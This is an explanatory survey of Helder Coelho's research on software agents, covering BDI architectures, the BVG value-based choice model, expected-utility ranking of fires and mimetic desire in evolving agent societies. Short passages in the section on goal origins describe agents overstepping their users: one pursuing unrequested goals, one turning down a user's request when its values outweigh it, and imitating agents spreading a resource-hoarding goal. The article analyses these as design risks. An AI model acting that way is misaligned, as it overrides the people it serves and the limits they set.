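# Helder Coelho's research on multi-agent systems, agent architectures and value-based decision making

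## Coelho's research and the belief-desire-intention agent

Helder Coelho is a Portuguese computer scientist and emeritus professor at the University of Lisbon. Most of his research concerns software agents, which are programs that perceive their surroundings, decide and act without step-by-step instructions from a person. With students and colleagues, he has studied the mental states an agent needs to decide for itself, how it chooses between goals and where those goals come from. They have also studied how groups of agents behave in simulated societies.

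Coelho trained as an electrical engineer in Lisbon and took his doctorate in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh in 1980. According to his University of Lisbon staff profile, *Hélder Coelho*, he co-founded Portuguese AI research in 1973 at the National Laboratory for Civil Engineering. He held a chair in Lisbon from 1995 to 2014. IST Press's biography, *Helder Coelho*, also counts him among the founders in Portugal of complexity science, the study of systems whose overall behaviour arises from many interacting parts. The dblp bibliography page *Helder Coelho* lists 105 conference papers between 1982 and 2022, nearly all co-authored. He worked with Milton Corrêa on mental states, Luís Antunes on choice and values, José Castro Caldas on markets and institutions, Rosa Vicari on teaching systems, and Nuno David and Jaime Sichman on the method of social simulation.

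### Agents and architectures

In *Idealização de Mentes* ("Idealisation of Minds"), Coelho (2014) brings together much of this work. He wrote the essay for an online compendium of analytic philosophy, so it surveys many designs briefly and gives few test results. He defines an agent as something that perceives its surroundings through sensors, scans its environment for what it needs to know, and acts through actuators. He also describes an agent as a set of internal states plus a set of behavioural rules. A multi-agent system consists of several such agents that share an environment and affect one another.

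An agent's architecture specifies its parts and how information passes between them to produce action. The simplest architecture has three parts in sequence (perception, control and action). This is nearly enough for some creatures, such as a bee, which needs only perception and communication to tell other bees where food is. Following Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, Coelho distinguishes four kinds of agent. Some react by fixed rules and have no memory, some react by rules but keep an internal state, some search and plan for a goal, and some maximise a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. He advises designers to make an agent's mind more complex only when the problem requires more realism, and thinks that purely reactive agents often suffice for social and political simulations.

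### From a theory of intention to a program

The belief-desire-intention model, or BDI, suits problems where reacting is not enough. It grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 account of how people plan. Francisco Coelho's doctoral thesis, *Emergência e Colapso de Poder* ("Emergence and Collapse of Power", 2005), which Helder Coelho supervised, explains that the model appealed to programmers because forming an intention narrows what is left to think about. Someone who has decided to take the train no longer compares flights each time the weather changes. A program with limited computing time likewise cannot weigh every alternative again whenever its environment changes. Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky built the first working system based on this idea, the Procedural Reasoning System, in 1987, and Bratman helped to design another, IRMA, for a world laid out like a chessboard.

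A BDI agent keeps records of its beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs describe the world as the agent takes it to be, and they may be wrong. Its desires are its preferences about how the world should be; in JaKtA, a current framework for programming BDI agents, they are goals to achieve, test or maintain. Its intentions are the desires or goals it has committed to working on. This use of the words depends little on whether a program really has mental states. Coelho relies on John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who held that people may ascribe beliefs to a machine when the ascription carries the same information as it would about a person, and that doing so is useful when it helps them understand, repair or improve the machine.

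The program itself is a loop, which Coelho takes from Michael Wooldridge's 2002 textbook:

1. Observe the world.
2. Update the internal model, that is, the beliefs.
3. Deliberate on which intention to achieve next.
4. Find a plan for that intention by means-ends reasoning.
5. Execute the plan, then start again.

The agent applies three functions between observing and executing. Belief revision updates its beliefs from a new percept, deliberation derives intentions from beliefs, and means-ends reasoning derives a plan from beliefs and intentions. Desires are not part of any of these functions, but they appear in Coelho's description of practical reasoning, which has two levels. On the first, the agent's current intentions and plans set the problems to solve and filter out options that conflict with them. On the second, the agent weighs reasons drawn from its desires and beliefs to choose among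 the remaining options.

Corrêa's 1994 doctoral thesis dealt with robots that talked to one another about getting from one room to the next through a door with a lock and key. A simplified robot of that kind can illustrate the loop. It stands in room A and has two desires, to be in room B and to keep its battery charged. It pushes the door and the door does not move, so it replaces its belief that the door is open with the belief that it is locked. Because the battery is nearly full, deliberation produces the intention to be in room B. The robot then searches its library of plans, each listed with its required conditions and its effects. One plan gets a robot through a locked door but requires a key. The robot has no key but believes that a second robot has one, so it chains two plans, first fetching the key and then unlocking the door and driving through. It executes them and begins the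 next pass of the loop in room B.

If the robot had started with an intention, such as delivering a parcel to room B within ten minutes, the first level would have ruled out an hour at the charger before the robot weighed its options. Bratman described this way in which intentions reduce deliberation. The drawback is that the loop, read literally, makes the robot finish its plan before it looks again, so it would fetch the key even if somebody unlocked the door in the meantime. A designer who expects the environment to change has to make the agent check its surroundings while it carries out a plan, and must decide how often.

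Coelho himself points out a second limit. The agent picks plans from its library and carries them out, but it does not create them. He leaves that job to the designer and the programmer.

### BDI and the Markov decision process

Coelho sets BDI beside the other model of mind that he finds in frequent use, the Markov decision process (MDP). Francisco Coelho gives its simplest form. There is a set of states S and a set of actions A. A reward function R(s, a) scores each action in each state, and a transition function T(s, a) gives the state that follows. A solution is a policy P, which names an action for every state and makes the total reward as large as possible:

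R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(sₙ, aₙ), where aᵢ = P(sᵢ) and sᵢ₊₁ = T(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Fuller versions replace the single fixed next state with a probability for each possible next state. If the agent cannot observe the current state directly, it uses a probability for each possible state, based on its past observations and actions.

For the robot at the door, a state would record its position, whether the door is locked and whether it holds the key. With twenty positions, that makes 80 states. The policy covers all of them, including the one in which somebody else has opened the door, so this robot would turn round at once and drive through. But the number of states grows quickly, and ten doors with ten keys give about 21 million. The BDI robot uses only a handful of plans and rules, though nobody has shown that any of them is the best possible.

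Coelho draws a similar contrast. BDI reasons qualitatively, with high-level components and heuristics, and he recommends it for large problems such as air traffic control. The MDP works with primitive actions and rewards, searches over the long term and maximises a utility function. He recommends it for environments ruled by chance, such as disasters, crises and markets. He offers no experiment to support this division, and it is best taken as a practitioner's rule of thumb. It also conflicts slightly with the thesis, where Francisco Coelho judges that MDPs with hidden states may take too much computation to steer an agent in real time, because a crisis leaves little time to compute. Both views can hold if the designer can compute the policy beforehand or accept one that is merely good enough. The models can also be combined, and the thesis cites a 2005 proposal by Milind Tambe and colleagues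 to use BDI-style plans to guide the search for a policy.

### Enlarging the agent's mind

After the robot asks for the key, it should wait for an answer and notice if none comes. A belief that the other robot will reply does not fully represent this waiting, and neither does a desire for a reply. Corrêa and Coelho, who came to the problem through their work on conversation, therefore added a fourth mental state to the three-part model: expectation, which represents the agent waiting for some event. Coelho calls the enlarged model BDIE. Other models change the list of mental states differently. BOID adds obligations for agents that must deal with norms, and BVG, which Antunes and Coelho designed, keeps beliefs but replaces desires and intentions with values and goals.

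With so many candidates for a mental state, the designer needs a way to say what any one of them is. The labels "desire" and "intention" do not settle which of two desires should win, or when the agent should drop an intention. Corrêa and Coelho therefore stopped treating mental states as basic and built them from smaller components. Corrêa and Coelho (2010) arrange these in a table with three kinds of entry:

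- **Attributes** describe the state. Besides its content, a statement about some situation in the world, they include its importance, urgency, intensity, insistence and uncertainty, and how far it remains unsatisfied.
- **Laws** fix how one mental state can give rise to another.
- **Controls** trigger, filter and select states, and can suspend or cancel them.

If the robot has an unsatisfied desire to be in room B and believes the door is locked, a law might produce an intention to get the key. Another law might produce an expectation of a reply once the robot has asked. If no reply comes, a control could suspend the first plan and trigger a search for a different key. How long the robot waits would depend on urgency.

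The table lets designers describe an architecture as a selection of mental states from a larger space and compare seemingly unrelated agents attribute by attribute. By 2010 the framework also covered collective states, which belong to a group. Corrêa and Coelho explain social action by the causal relations between individual and collective states, and support this account with observation from clinical psychology and with agent experiments. The additional attributes make the framework more expressive, but they also give the designer more quantities to set.

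Francisco Coelho found a different gap in BDI. He argues that it explains how an agent selects future actions but not what it does at this moment, because intending to act later is not the same as having the power to intervene now. The practical conflict he had in mind is that an agent in an unpredictable environment has to pursue its goals and still act in time. Agents that search for the best action tend to stall on the computation, while reactive agents stall in any situation their rules don't cover.

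His answer centres on individual power, roughly the set of an agent's abilities, meaning power to do things rather than power over others. Its internal sources include knowledge and the structure of the agent's control. Within that structure he places a will between beliefs and intentions, where it filters desires and coordinates the agent's commitments. The designer can also set the agent's character there, so that a stubborn agent sticks to its intentions and a curious one spends much of its activity exploring. The thesis proves that the resulting architecture can reproduce both a reactive agent and a practical-reasoning agent of the BDI type. For knowledge, Francisco Coelho devised a measure of how predictable a series of observations is, so that an agent can judge how far to trust a forecast. Computing this measure at every point of a series of 2,000 records took about 24 hours on a laptop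 of the time.

He tested these ideas together in a simulated contest between two teams of Mars explorers that collect samples. The reference team was purely reactive. The test team had the will, the predictability measure and "meta-agents", small agents that exist in another agent's mental space and act on its mental states. The test team won regularly and by a wide margin. He attributes this partly to the flexible control and partly to the test team's storage and use of information about its surroundings. Because he made all the additions at once, it is impossible to tell from the contest how much the will contributed. Because the opponents were reactive, the result also does not show that an agent with a will outperforms an ordinary BDI agent, the model he had set out to improve.

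### Who supplies the first mental states

All these designs describe how an agent uses its mental states, but someone must still specify the beliefs, desires and plans it starts with. This takes longer for agents with richer minds.

BDI researchers are still working on it. Martínez-Hernández, García-Morales and colleagues (2026), in *A Belief Model for BDI Agents Derived from Roles and Personality Traits*, observe that designers mostly set initial beliefs by hand and by intuition, so two agents with similar personalities can end up with arbitrarily different beliefs. Their Personality-Role-Belief model instead derives beliefs, starting from scores between 0 and 1 on the facets of the Five-Factor Model, a standard description of personality. An agent takes on a social role, such as student leader, if the relevant scores are over 0.6 or under 0.4, and each role adds a set of beliefs. The strength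 of a belief is a weighted average of facet scores plus an adjustment for each active role, limited to the range 0 to 1.

The numbers come partly from surveys of 49, 38 and 38 people, most of them students. The researchers revised several of their initial estimates to fit the responses. They had expected altruism to carry a weight of 0.4 in how much an agent values friendship, but lowered it to 0.24 after the survey. They had rated the leader role's effect on valuing teamwork as moderate, about 0.3, but 60.5% of respondents called it strong, which corresponds to 0.5 in the model. With this change, every leader whose personality alone gives teamwork a value of 0.5 or more now values it at exactly 1, so the differences between those leaders disappear.

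Some of the survey results are too weak to support a parameter. When asked whether the role of isolated student strengthens or weakens the value placed on friendship, 18 of 38 people (47.4%) chose one answer and 17 (44.7%) chose the other. Martínez-Hernández and colleagues use the more common answer to set the parameter's sign. They also use the same surveys to set the parameters and to validate them, and the surveys measure how students see the roles, not how the finished agents behave. The method does make the starting beliefs reproducible, since the same scores always yield the same profile. But a person still has to list the roles and the beliefs that go with them, and the model doesn't supply any desires.

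## Choosing by several values: the BVG architecture

An agent must still decide which of its desires to pursue. Trigo and Coelho (2008) point out in *Decisions with multiple simultaneous goals and uncertain causal effects* that BDI has no framework for this decision, so a human designer usually codes a heuristic. Luís Antunes and Coelho designed BVG (beliefs, values and goals) around this choice. Antunes's publication list at the Universidade de Lisboa includes a 1997 workshop paper on "value-based motivated agents", and he completed a doctoral thesis under Coelho in 2001.

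A value in BVG is a dimension, moral or otherwise, along which an agent evaluates a situation. Taste and price, for example, are values for someone buying wine.

### From candidate goals to a decision

A BVG agent decides in four steps:

1. It starts with a set of candidate goals that it could pursue next.
2. It evaluates the situation along several values, using its beliefs.
3. It compares these evaluations, chooses a goal and acts on it.
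4. It feeds the consequences of the action back into its decision mechanism, which changes how it chooses on later occasions.

In his lecture slides *A Arte do Simulacro* ("The Art of the Simulacrum"), Coelho (2007) divides the process more finely. The agent perceives the world, gathers information, estimates how likely things are, deliberates, filters its options in real time and executes the result. His diagram also includes importance, intensity, urgency and persistence. He calls these "values" in his 2014 essay, where he describes BVG as organised around a calculus of importance. They differ in kind from taste or price, because urgency describes how pressing a goal is at a given moment, while price describes the thing on offer. A designer therefore has two sets of quantities, and Coelho does not explain in either the slides or the essay how the agent should combine them.

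In the abstract of *Decisions Based upon Multiple Values*, Antunes and Coelho (1999) say they sketched a calculus for the decision and tested the ideas in an experiment, but they give no formula, experimental design or results. The abstract shows what they designed but not how well their agents chose.

### Why values are neither beliefs nor goals

Antunes and Coelho introduced values to represent an agent's preferences, which in their view cannot be reduced to beliefs, goals or a combination of the two. Suppose two people each want a wine to take to dinner. Both believe that one wine costs 40 euros and tastes superb, and that another costs 8 euros and tastes decent. If they choose different wines, the difference must come from how much each cares about taste and money, because they have the same beliefs and the same goal.

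A designer could replace the thrifty buyer's value with a second goal, to spend less than 10 euros. This produces the right purchase, but the buyer either meets such a goal or fails to, so it doesn't separate a bottle at 8 euros from one at 3, and it gives no guidance if every bottle costs more than 10. The designer could change the goal to spending as little as possible, weighed against taste, but that would be a value. *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) treats a value as both a very abstract goal and a metric for comparing situations. The claim that values can't be reduced to goals therefore holds only if "goal" has its narrow sense, a state that the agent may set out to bring about.

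### The case against utility alone

Antunes, Faria and Coelho (2001), in *Choice*, used values to criticise the classical rational agent, which picks whichever option its utility function scores highest. They argue that there is no single way of deciding, and that a utility function alone cannot adequately support a decision constrained by qualitative features. Their examples are selecting a wine and putting together a football team. They want to base an agent's rationality on choice rather than search, and they measure its autonomy by its ability to choose according to its precise context.

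The abstract gives no details of how the examples work, but they are clearly awkward for a method that searches for the highest number. Taste has no natural unit, and the right wine depends on the food. A footballer's worth depends on the rest of the team, so if a coach just added up individual ratings, the highest-rated eleven might contain four centre-forwards and no goalkeeper. The coach could rate whole teams instead, but a squad of 25 yields about 4.5 million possible elevens, and the search would need a way to score each of them.

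### An illustration with three wines

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the BVG papers. An agent scores three wines from 0 to 10 on taste, cheapness and rarity. For each wine, it multiplies each score by a weight for that value and adds the results.

| Wine | Taste | Cheapness | Rarity | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
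| A | 9 | 2 | 6 | **6.3** | 5.6 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6.0 | **6.2** |
| C | 7 | 6 | 4 | 6.1 | 6.0 |

With the first weights, the agent buys A. It then regrets the price and moves a tenth of the total weight from taste to cheapness, so next time it buys B. This is a simple form of the feedback in step four.

If the agent keeps the first weights but refuses any wine that scores below 5 on cheapness, it excludes A, and C beats B by 6.1 to 6.0. No change of weights alone could have made C win. On every value, C lies one third of the way from B to A, so its total is always a third of A's plus two thirds of B's, which can equal the other two totals but never exceed both.

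### Is BVG a utility function after all?

The main objection to the case against utility is that a weighted sum of values is itself a utility function. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the theory in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, which Antunes, Faria and Coelho cite. In its simplest form, the utility of an option x is

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

where each u scores the option on one attribute and each w is a weight. Pimentel describes multicriteria decision-making in much the same way. The decision-maker rates every alternative on each criterion, settles which criteria matter more, and judges how much of one to give up for another. The wine agent does this when it computes its totals, so having several values does not take it beyond utility theory. Keeney and Raiffa also allow for terms that multiply attributes together, which covers cases where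 the worth of one attribute depends on the level of another.

Other parts of BVG fare better, though how much better depends on how broadly one defines a utility function.

A weighted sum cannot represent a threshold, the simplest kind of filter, as wine C shows, but other utility functions can. For example, a designer can write a function that gives every wine below the minimum a score of zero and leaves the other totals unchanged. An agent maximising that function also buys C.

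If an agent's preference depends on context, so that it wants wine A for an anniversary and wine B for a picnic, it has no single fixed ranking of wines. But the designer can cover both purchases with one function by assigning numbers to pairs of a bottle and an occasion.

Feedback is the hardest part of BVG to capture with a utility function. After the regret, the agent applies a different standard from the one it used before, so no fixed function of the wines describes both choices. A function that also takes the agent's whole history as an input could describe them, but such a function can fit any sequence of choices, so it does little to explain or predict them. BVG still has a difficulty, because something must determine how far regret shifts the weights. If the agent shifts them to maximise its long-run satisfaction, it is again using a utility function, this time to choose its weights.

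BVG's calculus of values also needs numerical scores, just as a utility function does. Someone had to rate the taste of wine A as a 9, so the complaint about qualitative features applies to both approaches.

The 2001 argument is therefore strongest when read literally, as a claim that a utility function alone is not enough to support a decision. An agent also needs some way to exclude options, notice its context and revise its standards. Having these parts matters more than whether the designer calls the whole arrangement a utility function.

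Antunes and Coelho continued to distrust utility. *The Geometry of Desire* (Antunes, Nunes and Coelho, 2014) says that Herbert Simon's early work discredited utility theory, but concedes that the theory is hard to replace in concrete agent designs. The paper also raises a psychological objection. An economist can explain buying a stranger a cup of coffee by the satisfaction it gives the buyer, but hardly anyone would decide to do it by calculating that satisfaction. This objection matters for simulating how people decide, but less for engineering a program that only needs to choose well.

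### Emotion as a control on deciding

In *Redesigning the Agents' Decision Machinery*, Antunes and Coelho (2000) extended BVG by considering where an agent's goals come from, adapting the decision mechanism to a wider range of situations, and introducing emotion as a "meta-level" control. Such a control acts on the process of deciding. In the wine example, emotion might determine how many bottles the agent compares, which values it attends to first, or when it stops comparing and buys, rather than adding a fourth column of scores. An agent in a state resembling alarm could look only at the most pressing value and act at once.

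Antunes and Coelho cite earlier work on artificial emotions by Luís Botelho and Coelho, who published papers between 1996 and 1998 on how emotion can shift an agent's attention and how agents can learn emotions. Botelho and Coelho also designed an architecture called Salt&Pepper, which, according to Coelho's slides, combines a model of memory and decision-making with a mechanism that generates affects and guides behaviour.

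They also cite as an influence the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who argued that people reason badly about their own lives when brain damage has impaired their emotions. In a card game that Damasio and colleagues reported in 1997, healthy players began choosing from the better decks before they could explain which decks were better. Such an early signal would help an agent with too little time to deliberate. But this evidence concerns people, and to find out whether an artificial emotion improves a program's choices, a researcher would have to run the same agent with and without it.

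### Ranking fires by expected utility

Coelho did not avoid utility functions in all his work. With Paulo Trigo, he used one to rank goals in disaster response, where an agent may learn of several fires at once and cannot fight them all. Trigo and Coelho treat each goal as a yes-or-no decision, to pursue it or ignore it. The expected utility of a decision d is the sum, over the states s that might follow, of each state's probability times its utility:

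eu(d) = Σ P(s | d) × u(s).

The importance of a goal g is then the difference that pursuing it makes:

importance(g) = eu(pursue g) − eu(ignore g).

The agent subtracts the expected utility of not pursuing a goal from that of pursuing it, because the difference measures how much its action would add. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fire in an isolated shed has an expected utility of 0.9 if a crew attends and 0.8 if nobody does, because it will probably burn out by itself. A school fire has 0.6 with a crew and 0.2 without. The crew would add only 0.1 at the shed but 0.4 at the school, so it should go to the school, even though the shed has the higher expected utility either way. If two goals tie on this difference, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility when pursued. If they tie on that as well, it is indifferent and may pick at random.

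Trigo and Coelho obtained the numbers from an influence diagram, a graph that links what an agent observes, what it decides, what may happen and how much it values each result. Their agent observes a fire's intensity, the building's total floor area and the density of the neighbourhood. It cannot observe how much damage the fire will eventually do, so it uses probabilities for low, medium and high damage. One utility table covers the threat to neighbouring buildings and another the expected damage to the building itself. These tables resemble two values in BVG. Trigo and Coelho filled in the tables using three rules of thumb: early fires are easier to put out, fires in small buildings take less time, and fires in dense neighbourhoods are more urgent.

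They applied the method to two early fires about 90 metres apart in RoboCupRescue, a disaster simulator, on a map of the Nagata ward in Kobe. One fire was in a small building near the harbour with few others around it, and the other was in a medium-sized building closely surrounded by others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the surrounded building scored 0.73 and the harbour building 0.53, so the agent would go to the surrounded building first, although the other fire was easier to put out. The full ranking contains similar trade-offs. For example, a fire that had already grown in a small building in a dense area (0.69) ranked ahead of an early fire in a large building in an area of medium density (0.66).

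Trigo and Coelho also argue that the method saves the designer work. They count 81 situations, from four variables with three levels each. Ranking these by hand would take between 514 and 3,240 pairwise comparisons, whereas the designer fills in only 24 entries in the utility tables. This overstates the saving somewhat, because one of the four variables is the destruction, which the agent can't observe when it decides. That leaves 27 situations to rank, with at most 351 comparisons. The 24 entries also exclude the table of probabilities for the destruction, which the designer must supply. The saving is still considerable, and it grows as designers add variables.

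In their test, Trigo and Coelho checked that the ranking agreed with the rules of thumb they had used to build it. They did not report whether agents using the ranking saved more buildings. They accept that a firefighting specialist might dispute the rules.

Compared with BVG, the method explicitly accounts for uncertainty and the loss from not pursuing a goal, and another researcher could recompute its numbers. It has no feedback step, so an agent that fought the wrong fire would rank the same fires the same way next time.

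### Later agents that choose by values

Other researchers have since built agents around values, more often moral and social ones. In *Agent Decision Making Using Argumentation About Actions*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney added value functions to the BDI model and had agents settle conflicts between values through a formal exchange of arguments. In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner trace interest in the field to a wish to guarantee that automated decisions meet ethical requirements.

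Cranefield and colleagues worked on a problem close to that of BVG, though their agent chooses between plans for a given goal, while a BVG agent chooses between goals. Their example is a robot that orders and serves meals to an elderly person. It can offer pizza, a frozen meal or toast, and the designer marks each plan with its effects. Eating the pizza lowers health by 5 points, the frozen meal raises it by 10, and toast lowers it by 10. The robot picks a plan by a weighted sum, but the weights change. Each value v has a target T(v) and a current level of satisfaction S(v), which decays when nothing promotes it. Its importance for a goal g is

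CI(v) = sal(v, g) × f(T(v) − S(v)),

where sal(v, g) is the value's relevance to that goal and the designer chooses the function f. After several days of pizza, the user's health level would be well below its target, so health would count for more and the robot would become likelier to serve the frozen meal.

The robot's weights change from day to day, which is a concrete version of the feedback that BVG calls for. The model also supports the objection from utility theory, because the rule that changes the weights is fixed. If the current satisfaction levels count as part of the situation, one unchanging function describes all of the robot's choices. Cranefield and colleagues cite the same 1989 paper on values, by Maria Miceli and Cristiano Castelfranchi, that Antunes and Coelho cited in 1999, which shows a common background but does not establish that BVG influenced the later work.

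In all these designs a person supplies the scores and weights. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a program meant to infer them from human behaviour. Given a list of relevant values, the program learns a grounding for each value, which measures how well an action or outcome serves it in a particular setting. It also learns each agent's value system, the weights the agent gives to the different values. It learns both from demonstrations of what people do and from comparisons in which they prefer one course of action to another. The researchers tested it in two simulations, one about firefighters and one about choosing routes on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. The groundings were especially hard to learn in the firefighter simulation. In the road simulation the values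 were correlated, which made it harder to tell which of them a driver cared about.

Many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note. In the wine example, if an observer sees someone choose A and knows that rarity has a weight of 0.2, the weight on taste could still be anything from about 0.47 to 0.8. Observing more choices, among different wines, would narrow the range.

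Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues model a value system as a weighted sum, the form that Antunes and Coelho thought insufficient on its own. Such a model would have difficulty with a shopper who buys C because of a strict budget. With the scores in the table, no weights make C the best choice, so the closest explanation is a three-way tie. A program that also learns the grounding could do better by giving every wine over the budget a very low score for cheapness. It would then predict the purchase correctly but represent the shopper's firm limit as a strong dislike of high prices, which a good enough wine could outweigh.

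## Where an agent's goals come from

A BVG agent chooses among candidate goals, and in *Redesigning the Agents’ Decision Machinery*, Antunes and Coelho treat the source of those goals as a matter of autonomy. Autonomy affects which new goals an agent adopts and which of its goals it addresses next, and they advise designers to use it sparingly. An agent with too much autonomy pursues its own goals instead of its user's. For example, a wine-buying agent might start collecting rare bottles its user didn't request. An agent with too little depends on the user's commands and choices, so the wine buyer would need approval for every bottle it considered.

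They also observe that a multi-agent environment is unpredictable mainly because its agents are autonomous. Giving every agent more freedom therefore makes each agent's task harder.

### Adopting a goal from another agent

In *Choice*, Antunes, Faria and Coelho propose that an agent can use its values to decide whether to adopt another agent's goal. Their abstract gives no procedure, but the wine buyer from the previous section can illustrate the principle, again with invented numbers.

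Suppose another agent invites the buyer to share a case of table wine that scores 6 for taste, 9 for cheapness and 2 for rarity. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the case totals 6.1. The buyer declines because its own best option, wine A, totals 6.3. After it regrets the price of A and changes its weights to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the case totals 6.4 against 6.2 for wine B, so it accepts.

This is a middle course between the two kinds of failure, since the user sets the values but need not approve each goal. The user's control is then indirect, and the agent can turn down a user's request if it counts as one more proposal. The designer could exempt the user's requests from the comparison, or add a value for the user's wishes, though high enough scores on other values might outweigh it. An agent that revises its weights in response to feedback also changes which outside goals it will accept.

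### Why desires need an explanation

In *The Geometry of Desire*, Antunes and colleagues examine the desires behind an agent's intentions. BDI researchers have studied how an agent turns desires into intentions, and principles of rationality govern that step. But no definition of rationality specifies what an agent should desire, and desires may even be incoherent or irrational. Since intentions come from desires, whoever supplies the desires determines the agent's ultimate goals. In most BDI systems the designer does this, which is why they call desire the "key connection to the agents' creator".

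Designers traditionally base an agent's desires on bodily needs, such as food for a person or a power source for a robot. Antunes and colleagues doubt that this explains much of what people do once they have met their basic needs. They cite Adam Smith's remark that a frugal life could satisfy those needs, and add that a need stops once satisfied, whereas a desire comes back stronger. They also cite the economist Richard Easterlin, who found that beyond a certain level of welfare, economic growth does not raise the happiness people report; comparisons with their neighbours seem to matter more.

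Their other reason is that in an exploratory simulation, the researcher may not know what to look for, and agents with fixed goals are less likely to discover it. They draw on Kenneth Stanley's idea that one sometimes has to abandon a goal to achieve it. Coelho (2014) describes the technique behind this idea, novelty search, in *A Última Lição* ("The Last Lesson"), the short book he wrote instead of giving a farewell lecture. An evolutionary program normally keeps the candidates that score best on some measure of progress, but the measure can mislead. If a robot in a maze is rewarded for being close to the exit, it may settle in a dead end on the other side of the wall. Novelty search instead rewards behaviour that differs from what came before.

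Antunes and colleagues want agents to acquire goals in yet another way, through envy, imitation and competition.

### Girard's triangle

They take this idea from René Girard, who developed a theory of desire from the novels of Cervantes, Stendhal, Flaubert, Proust and Dostoyevsky. In a conventional model, a subject desires an object. Girard adds a mediator, someone the subject admires and imitates, knowingly or not. The subject wants the object because the mediator wants it. Coelho illustrates the triangle with the love affairs in Stendhal's *The Red and the Black*, where the mediator alternately moves closer to one character and the other.

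The subject and the mediator share a passion, which creates some empathy between them. Often only one of them can have the object, so they also become rivals. Desire may even fade without the rivalry. Girard held that, at a deeper level, the subject wants the object in the hope of gaining the mediator's apparent self-sufficiency. Advertisers exploit this hope with the contradictory message that people will become independent by imitating the model in the picture.

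In double mediation, two people imitate each other. Antunes and colleagues follow the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy's account of it, which runs as follows:

1. A chance sign leads A to believe that B wants an object. B does not.
2. A therefore wants the object too and rushes to get it first.
3. B sees A rushing and, by imitation, starts to want it.
4. A's belief about B is now true.

Suppose A sees B glance at a dusty bottle of wine in a shop and wrongly concludes that B wants it. A reaches for it, B does too, and they may end up bidding against each other for a wine that neither had noticed a minute earlier. A would not discover the mistake by updating its beliefs after new observations, as a BDI agent does, because by the time A looks again, B does want the bottle.

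Dupuy finds the same mechanism in markets. Standard economics relies on negative feedback, in which a rising price discourages buyers and brings the market back to equilibrium. Imitation creates positive feedback, in which each buyer's interest attracts more buyers until the object seems valuable in itself and everyone has forgotten how the interest began. The object may be arbitrary at first, so the outcome isn't guaranteed to be the best one available.

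Antunes and colleagues acknowledge that a society of imitators also needs somebody to imitate. They suspect this has deterred computer scientists from using the principle, since a researcher has to start an artificial society from nothing, whereas human societies never begin that way. Double mediation suggests a way around the problem, because A needs only a mistaken belief about B, which random errors could supply. The designer still has to build in A's tendency to imitate, and so specifies a rule for acquiring desires instead of a list of them.

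### Agents that evolve by imitation

In the proposed implementation, each agent keeps a collection of policies and follows one of them towards a goal. Independent measures, which may include closeness to the goal, evaluate its behaviour. A "meta-policy" governs how the agent acquires new goals and policies from its neighbours.

The policies evolve by Cartesian genetic programming, a method that Julian Miller developed. It represents a program as a set of numbered boxes, each applying a simple operation to the program's inputs or to the results of earlier boxes. A list of whole numbers records what each box does, where its inputs come from and which box supplies the output. The computer makes copies of the list, changes a few numbers in each at random, tests the resulting programs and keeps the best.

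For example, a simulated animal could have two inputs, its distance from food (input 0) and its energy (input 1), and a program that sets its speed:

| Box | Operation | Takes its values from |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | subtract | inputs 0 and 1 |
| 3 | multiply | box 2 and input 1 |
| 4 | take the larger | inputs 0 and 1 |

If the output comes from box 3, the speed is (distance − energy) × energy, and box 4 has no effect. If a mutation switches the output to box 4, the speed becomes whichever input is larger. So unused boxes can accumulate changes that don't affect behaviour until a later mutation connects them.

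Antunes and colleagues chose the method so that policies could build on themselves, and they describe the potential for complexity as unlimited. But the standard method fixes the number of boxes in advance, so an agent would need an extra operation to exceed that limit, such as one that uses a whole existing policy as a single box. They mention "adequate operators" but do not list them.

Two social mechanisms steer the search for new policies:

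- **Imitation** moves an agent's behaviour towards that of a mediator. The agent does not copy the mediator's program. It evolves a program of its own that produces similar behaviour in different surroundings.
- **Competition** makes an agent try to outperform its mediator on the same measure. This can push it to explore behaviour that it would otherwise have ignored, and it may drop its earlier goal for a while to do so.

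The designer also needs criteria for when an agent should imitate, compete or cooperate, and adds restrictions suited to the problem. These work like hidden rewards, which the agents do not know about but which affect which behaviour succeeds.

Antunes and colleagues report only a preliminary exploration, without figures. They placed agents in partially observable environments and evaluated the agents while they operated, so each trial of a policy changed the conditions for the next. They observed that information about context was decisive. A policy could earn a high reward in one situation for reasons that did not hold in another, and when the environment changed, the agent had to adapt or replace a successful policy.

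This observation is plausible, but it is not evidence for mimetic desire. Antunes and colleagues were still exploring the use of imitation and competition to address the problem of context. The observation also gives a reason for caution about imitation, since a neighbour may succeed because of its location. Evolving a new program for similar behaviour may help an agent that has a worthwhile goal and poor means of reaching it, but it doesn't help if the goal made sense only where the neighbour was.

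### What imitation adds and what it costs

Antunes and colleagues overstate their novelty when they say that nobody had previously applied imitation so close to the source of behaviour. Batta (2012), in *Endogenization of Time and Spatial Traits in Metamimetic Games*, had already modelled agents in social dilemmas whose preferences could change and who learned from one another what to desire. Antunes and colleagues' work is more distinctive in combining imitation with evolving programs and open competition.

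They expect imitation to make agents more varied and to produce social behaviour that no designer planned. But copying also makes agents more alike. In a simple model that is not theirs, one randomly chosen agent at a time copies another's goal. A group of 100 will eventually share a single goal, and a goal that only one agent held at the start has a 1 in 100 chance of becoming the shared one. Lasting variety must therefore come from something else, such as copying errors, different surroundings or the effort to outdo a rival.

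The same model shows how a bad goal could spread. If agents copy goals purely at random, a harmful goal is as likely to spread as any other. If they prefer to copy neighbours who look successful, its chance of spreading depends on how successful it makes its holder look, which may have little to do with what the user wants. An agent that hoards a shared resource, for instance, could look very successful to its neighbours, and competition might then make them hoard more.

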